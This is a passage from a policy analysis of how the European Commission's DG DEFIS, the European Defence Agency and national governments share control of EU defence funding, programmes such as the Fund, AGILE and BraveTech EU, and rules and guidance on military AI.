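On this estimate, Costa's plan would cut the proposed defence funding by about a third. The estimate assumes that Costa's percentage covers the same items as the Commission's figure, including security and space, and uses the same prices. If the percentage covers defence alone, the result could be quite different.

The European Parliament's lead negotiators rejected Costa's total as too low. One of them, Siegfried Mureșan, said it could not pay for new priorities such as defence without affecting existing ones such as agriculture and regional aid, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). Leaders then failed to agree at a special summit in late November. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) describes serious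 doubt about a deal by the end of the year. The leaders are due to try again on 17 and 18 December, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *EU leaders leave €1.582 trillion budget unresolved after 12-hour summit* (2026).

The long-term budget needs the agreement of every government as well as the Parliament's consent, so the Commission's influence over defence depends on a decision that any member state can block. Governments used this power in the last budget talks, when they cut the Fund from the €13 billion the Commission had requested to about €8 billion, partly out of concern for relations with the first Trump administration, as Fiott recalls.

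### Whether the Commission exceeds its powers

Villafranca Izquierdo argues that the Commission has repeatedly presented defence policy as industrial policy. It offered EU money when national defence budgets were shrinking, supported technologies with both civilian and military uses, and wrote rules vague enough to give itself flexibility later. The clearest example is EDIRPA, which helps governments buy weapons for their armed forces and is much harder to describe as support for industry than helping companies develop or produce weapons. The EU introduced EDIRPA and ASAP as temporary emergency measures, but the Commission then proposed to continue their main features through EDIP.

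Some of the doubts came from the Commission's own lawyers, who, according to Haroche, wanted to read the treaty ban on EU money for military operations broadly. The Commission's industry department argued successfully that defence research creates jobs and makes firms more competitive, like research in any other industry. But the Commission was also telling governments that the Fund's real purpose was strategic, and some left-wing and German Social Democratic members of the European Parliament objected that an article on industrial competitiveness was therefore the wrong legal basis.

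Maulny, in the IRIS analysis, calls such legal fears unfounded. He writes that the Commission's defence initiatives always respond to requests from the Council, which can accept or reject them. ASAP fits this description, because EU leaders had called for more ammunition in March 2023. The Fund fits it less well. Haroche traces the idea to a June 2016 note from the industry commissioner's office, and Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker announced it that September, surprising even members of the Commission's defence task force.

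Maulny's point that member states can refuse Commission proposals is stronger. They rejected a Commission idea in 2013 for the EU to buy and own technology with both civilian and military uses, and they could have rejected the Fund. Fiott dismisses the charge of a "power grab" because EU programmes leave sovereign defence decisions with governments. But governments cannot give the Commission new treaty powers just by voting for a regulation, and a qualified majority can adopt industrial programmes against the wishes of a few states. The industrial argument is reasonable for research and factories but weaker for purchasing, and only the Court of Justice can decide where the legal boundary lies.

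### Expertise and rivalry

Haroche predicted in 2018 that the Fund would lead to rivalry between the Commission and the Agency, because the Commission would need military and technical experts to run it and would then duplicate the Agency's work. "We cannot manage €1 billion with 15 guys," one interviewee said. The industry department set up a second defence unit in January 2018 and recruited experts from national administrations. Some Agency officials already saw duplication as a major risk.

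Eight years later, Håkansson finds that the Commission still lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to steer defence policy alone, and often relies on member states and the Agency. For example, the Agency manages 42 Fund projects for the Commission. In December 2017 the European Parliament had proposed going further by having the Agency run the Fund's programmes and giving it money of its own from the EU budget.

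These findings are compatible with Haroche's prediction, because two bodies can compete for influence and still need each other's staff. The 42 projects account for about 3% of the Fund's total budget, so the Commission could probably manage without this help. Its need for advice on what armed forces require is harder to measure, and that advice would be harder to replace. A much larger budget after 2027 might increase the need for advice, or might pay for enough experts inside DG DEFIS to reduce it.

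### Who chooses the projects

Governments have tried to limit the Commission's control from the beginning. France first wanted a board of national defence officials to write the work programme for the Fund's trial phase and approve it unanimously. The Commission's lawyers refused, according to Haroche, but governments obtained the requirement for a positive committee vote.

Ministers kept more direct control over EDIP's projects of common interest. The Council adopted the September 2026 list through an implementing decision (Council of the EU). Under the treaties, the Commission normally adopts such decisions, but legislators can reserve them for the Council in justified cases, as they did here. Kubilius's mandate was to lead the work on proposing projects, but ministers chose them.

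This addresses much of the concern about control, at least for the most visible projects, but it also weakens the claim that the Commission steers. The Commission's influence lies in the earlier and later stages, when officials draft programmes, set conditions and manage the money.

### Why each body needs the other

Maulny concludes in the IRIS analysis that Europe needs a partnership between the intergovernmental and Community approaches, and calls both the Agency and the Commission indispensable. In his view, governments can legitimately refuse individual Commission proposals, but not dismiss the Commission's role in defence altogether. He aims this partly at France, which would undermine its own case for a larger EU defence budget by attacking the institution that manages that budget.

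Håkansson reaches a similar position by starting from the Commission. He describes it as one part of a network of governments, companies, the EU and NATO, in which its financial power has grown faster than its expertise. The Agency has the opposite problem, because it has direct access to defence ministries but depends on them, and increasingly on the Commission, to fund what they agree. A partnership suits both for now, but it would be uneven if the Commission received close to €131 billion while the Agency's general budget stayed below €100 million a year.

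## Who steers defence AI

Military AI includes software that steers drones and ground robots, interprets sensor data and helps commanders plan. The war in Ukraine has shown that small companies with a civilian background have become important suppliers. They update their products far faster than ministries usually buy equipment.

DG DEFIS, the European Defence Agency and national governments each steer part of the EU's work on defence AI. DG DEFIS has the most influence over which AI research the EU pays for, while the Agency is stronger in field trials and shared guidance. National governments decide what their forces buy and how they use it.

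### Deciding what armed forces need

Work on AI, like work on other equipment, starts from the capability priorities that member states agree through the European Defence Agency. The Agency's expert groups, which bring together ministries, companies and researchers, then look at particular uses. According to the Agency, in 2025 they were studying AI in missiles and munitions and AI-based weather forecasting, and preparing a study of generative AI. A separate contract covers AI in air combat. The Agency's forum on autonomous systems has over 1,200 members from all 27 member states.

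This gives ministries an early view of what AI might do for them, but it does not give DG DEFIS a ranked list of AI projects to fund. In December 2025, the Commission adopted the Fund's 2026 programme, which included a topic on military cloud services. Defence ministers did not endorse a secure defence cloud as an opportunity for cooperation until November 2026. The Commission did not need to wait for them, because a topic only has to be consistent with the broad priorities from 2023.

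In October 2025, the European Parliamentary Research Service found that the Fund had helped to reduce duplication and increase European cooperation but needed closer integration with national planning, according to Defense News (2025). For AI, that would mean asking ministries earlier which systems they expect to buy.

### Choosing which AI research to fund

The 2026 programme has 31 topics and a budget of €1 billion. According to Defense News, half goes to major equipment, including a main battle tank and a missile interceptor, and a quarter to future technologies such as AI, quantum-secured networks and swarms of robots and drones.

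The European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026* gives the sums by category. AI appears by name in two of them:

| AI work | Budget |
|---|---|
| Swarms of small robots and drones that use AI to show troops what is happening around them | Part of €70 million, shared with military cloud services |
| An AI framework for military decision-making and training, supported by simulation | €16 million |

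Work with AI in its title receives between €16 million and €86 million, or under 9% of the programme. Other topics, such as semi-autonomous ships (€90 million), will probably also use AI, which would make the true share higher.

The European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) places the €16 million AI topic in a €110 million research call with six other topics. Tiko Pro's *Modelling & simulation-supported AI framework for military decision-making and training*, a consultancy's summary of the call, describes the work as a feasibility assessment and early development. The framework should connect to command-and-control systems and simulated training environments, and applicants must cover at least two uses. Proposals then go through the Fund's usual evaluation and committee vote. The winners will still be far from a product an army can use, and a later prototype would need the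 backing of at least two governments.

In the 2025 round, the Commission selected 57 of the 410 proposals it received, or about one in seven, according to the European Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results*. The winning teams included 634 organisations from 26 member states, Norway and Ukraine. Small and medium-sized companies made up 38% of these organisations and received 21% of the money.

DG DEFIS's power to draft topic descriptions has practical effects because applicants have to follow them closely. For example, a 2026 topic on cleaning up chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear contamination calls for a decision-support tool with one mode for experts and a simpler one for non-experts in an emergency.

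The drone-swarm work uses a different method, which the Commission calls a technological challenge. One topic pays teams to build competing systems, another pays an organiser to test them, and the Commission publishes a preliminary evaluation plan with the call. An early 2025 call listed on the funding portal FASI uses the same approach for conversational AI systems. These systems still make various errors and have no established performance measure, so the organiser has to test them all on the same data with the same metrics. In these challenges the Commission pays for the AI and also influences how engineers judge it.

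### Field trials and support for small companies

The Agency runs trials through its Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI). In 2025 HEDI held its first full-scale experimentation campaign at two Italian Army sites near Rome. The Brussels Times' *EU military innovation ramps up with unmanned tech trials* (2026) reports that the campaign tested drones and ground robots for logistics in field conditions. One of the drones was a heavy-lift model that can carry small cargo. The Agency counted 108 experts from 20 member states, Switzerland and Ukraine.

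The main result was a guide that ministries can use to buy autonomous logistics systems. This is a sensible product for a body that cannot buy for its members, because a ministry that starts from tested requirements has less work to do and is more likely to choose equipment that works with its neighbours'. HEDI also tested AI decision support for air and missile defence that year, after a 2024 project on AI in wargaming. In September 2025, the Agency, NATO and the Portuguese Navy ran an exercise off Portugal in which 24 nations tested about 300 uncrewed platforms.

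The Commission's EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), created in 2022 as part of the Fund, focuses on companies. It usually receives about 20% of the Fund's yearly budget, according to the European Commission's *EDF Indicative Multiannual Perspective 2025-2027*, but the European Commission (2025) announced that its share would be a quarter in 2026. The money pays for research grants, business coaching, hackathons, investment in company shares and introductions to possible customers. EUDIS also includes the drone-swarm challenge.

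AGILE, a €115 million programme for 2027, is the newest scheme. Its targets include AI, quantum technology and drones (European Commission, *€115 million Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 12 October 2026 (Council, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026).

AGILE removes several obstacles that small AI companies face in the Fund. The Council of the European Union's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), which governments endorsed in July, allows a single company to apply without partners in other countries. The EU can pay up to 100% of the cost, even for late-stage development, for which the Fund normally pays only a share. The Commission should finish its evaluation within four months of the application deadline, and products should be ready for use within one to three years. Euronews' *Can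 AGILE boost the EU's defence readiness?* forecasts 20 to 30 projects of €1 million to €5 million each.

| | HEDI | EUDIS | AGILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | The Agency | The Commission | The Commission |
| Mainly serves | Ministries and armed forces | Start-ups, small firms and research organisations | Individual small firms |
| Main activity | Field trials and advice for buyers | Grants, coaching and investment | Fast grants for products close to use |

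The Council of the European Union describes AGILE as fully complementary to the existing schemes, which is mostly right. A start-up could build its first system with EUDIS money, finish it under AGILE and show it to soldiers in a HEDI trial.

The schemes overlap slightly. EUDIS runs hackathons, and in 2025 HEDI held a "makeathon" where military academies and innovators built ground robots together. AGILE can pay for field tests and help combine orders from several countries, as the Agency does. Under AGILE's rules, the Commission is asked to draw on the Agency's field-testing work only "where appropriate". If the Commission sets up separate trials, small companies may have to prove the same product twice, and the same military experts may have to attend both sets of trials.

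The Agency also has limited influence over AGILE. The binding articles give it only an observer's seat in the committee, as in the Fund, although a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, would have it "closely associated" with choosing the military problems that companies must solve. The articles require the Commission to favour urgent needs shared by several member states. By July 2028 the Commission must report how many AGILE products governments and companies have taken up, which will be a better test of the programme than how fast it awards grants.

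### BraveTech EU

BraveTech EU is the clearest example of a project the two bodies share. Kubilius and Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced it in July 2025, and the Commission developed it with Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed programme for defence start-ups. It covers autonomous systems, air defence, battlefield communications and electronic warfare.

In the first phase, DG DEFIS pays a consortium of Civitta, Starburst Accelerator and Darkstar to find promising technology from European and Ukrainian companies. In the second, the Agency tests the selected products under conditions modelled on the war. According to Chomsky's *European Commission and European Defence Agency launch €35 million BraveTech EU phase*, the Commission agreed in April 2026 to pay the Agency €35 million for this work. Selection events will continue during the trials so new products can enter.

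The initiative should run for 42 months. If the Agency spends the money evenly, it will have an extra €10 million a year, about 13% of its 2027 general budget. *Countdown to 2030* (2026), from the Agency's magazine *European Defence Matters*, attributes the decision to the Agency's experience with earlier Commission projects. It counts 63 projects related to the Fund since 2021, worth €360.5 million in total.

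DG DEFIS has the money and contacts with start-ups, and the Agency can bring in military experts and test sites from the member states. The Commission has more control, because it designed the programme with Ukraine and chose the Agency to carry out one part of it. Ukraine also has unusual influence, because the technical problems to be solved come from its armed forces rather than from the EU's capability priorities.

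The trials should give ministries better evidence about what works, but no ministry has to buy a product that does well. A drone that suits Ukraine's front line may also need changes before a navy can use it in the Mediterranean. The Agency expected the first field tests in late 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the partnership leads to purchases.

### Legal limits on military AI

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2). The legislators reasoned that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for governing the use of lethal force. The Act can apply if a police force later adopts a military system for its own work.

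The EU therefore sets its firmest limits on military AI through funding conditions. AGILE may not fund "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking human targets. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures are exempt. Article 10 of the Fund's 2021 regulation contains a similar ban. The regulation also requires applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment, which the Commission screens before signing a grant agreement, with help from independent experts where necessary.

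These rules leave much open to interpretation. The ban concerns strikes against people, so it does not clearly cover a system that attacks drones or empty vehicles by itself. AGILE does not define "meaningful", and a person who has two seconds to cancel a strike may have only nominal control. The legislators also wanted the check to cause no delay. Under AGILE's fast procedure, the Commission may choose winners based on their own declarations of eligibility, although it must complete its checks before it pays them.

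The Commission applies these conditions, which the Parliament and the Council adopted. They cover only projects that receive EU money, so a government can still pay for a weapon the Fund excludes from its own budget, subject to national and international law. The conditions are therefore a limited constraint on a wealthy state with its own arms industry.

### The Agency's guidance on trustworthy AI

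The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* describes how to build military AI that its users can rely on. It came out of the Agency's Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence for Defence, and national defence ministries approved it before its publication in May 2025. Ten of its 16 authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Three came from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the Agency. Company engineers know how these systems fail, but their employers would have to pay for strict testing.

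Many of the recommendations deal with the difficulty of testing AI before it is used in combat. Because developers cannot foresee every situation, one recommendation is more "runtime assurance", which means monitoring a system while it operates and building in ways to stop or correct it. This matters most for drone swarms, where a fault in one machine can affect the others. Armed forces may also need to update an AI model overnight to counter a new enemy tactic, so another recommendation is a process for checking small changes quickly, with tests in controlled conditions before wider use.

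Training data is another problem, because military data is scarce and often secret. Developers can generate artificial data, but they need a way to measure how closely it matches real conditions. For generative AI in mission planning, the paper calls for common tests of accuracy, security and whether users can understand the system's advice. It also proposes a defence version of ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy civilian AI, and training so that staff don't treat the checklist as a formality.

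Several proposals would give the Agency more to do. It would maintain a database of AI technology that Europe can use without depending on outsiders, and its network of more than 300 military test centres could support trials. An expert group would select standards through EDSTAR, the Agency's reference system for defence standards.

The paper is meant as "food for thought" and is not binding, so ministries may use it or ignore it. It can still have an effect if governments put its tests into their contracts, because a company that wants to sell to several armies would then have to pass them.

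The white paper could also influence the Commission's programmes through EDSTAR. In its plans for 2025–2027, the Commission says the Fund will encourage member states to use common standards, and it gives EDSTAR as an example to build on. The Commission does not require them to follow the white paper. The white paper, in turn, lists EICACS, a project paid for by the Fund, among the relevant work on standards.

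The Agency's work on rules therefore overlaps with the Commission's. The Agency offers guidance, while the Commission's technological challenges produce tests that developers may adopt, and companies contribute to both. If the two bodies develop different tests for the same kind of AI, small companies will have the most trouble meeting both. DG DEFIS could help prevent this by using the Agency's published guidance when it writes evaluation plans.

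Neither the European Defence Agency nor DG DEFIS can decide how a national army uses AI. "The Agency can never replace national decision-making," Denk wrote in European Defence Matters in July 2026. A commander's authority to use an autonomous weapon comes from national command, and the soldiers who operate it follow national rules.

### Virkkunen and the link to civilian AI

Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen is responsible for the EU's civilian AI policy in the Commission and connects it to this work. Kubilius reports to her, so she also has some influence over the defence programmes. She has supported AGILE, which she called "the missing piece of the puzzle that helps defence solutions reach the market", according to Euronews.

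On 5 March 2026 Virkkunen visited the Agency for talks with Denk. The Brussels Times reports that they discussed joint procurement and cyber defence, and that the Agency presented the trials in Italy. Virkkunen spoke about better cooperation between civilian and military authorities. The article mentions no agreement on AI and no new role for her in military AI.

Her influence is likely to be greatest over technology with both civilian and military uses. A company that sells image-recognition software to a port and a navy has to follow the AI Act for the port's version, and may find it cheaper to build the navy's version to the same standard. Civilian rules could then affect military products without formally applying to them. But the Act was not written for combat, so ministries would still need their own tests for problems such as enemy deception and jammed communications.
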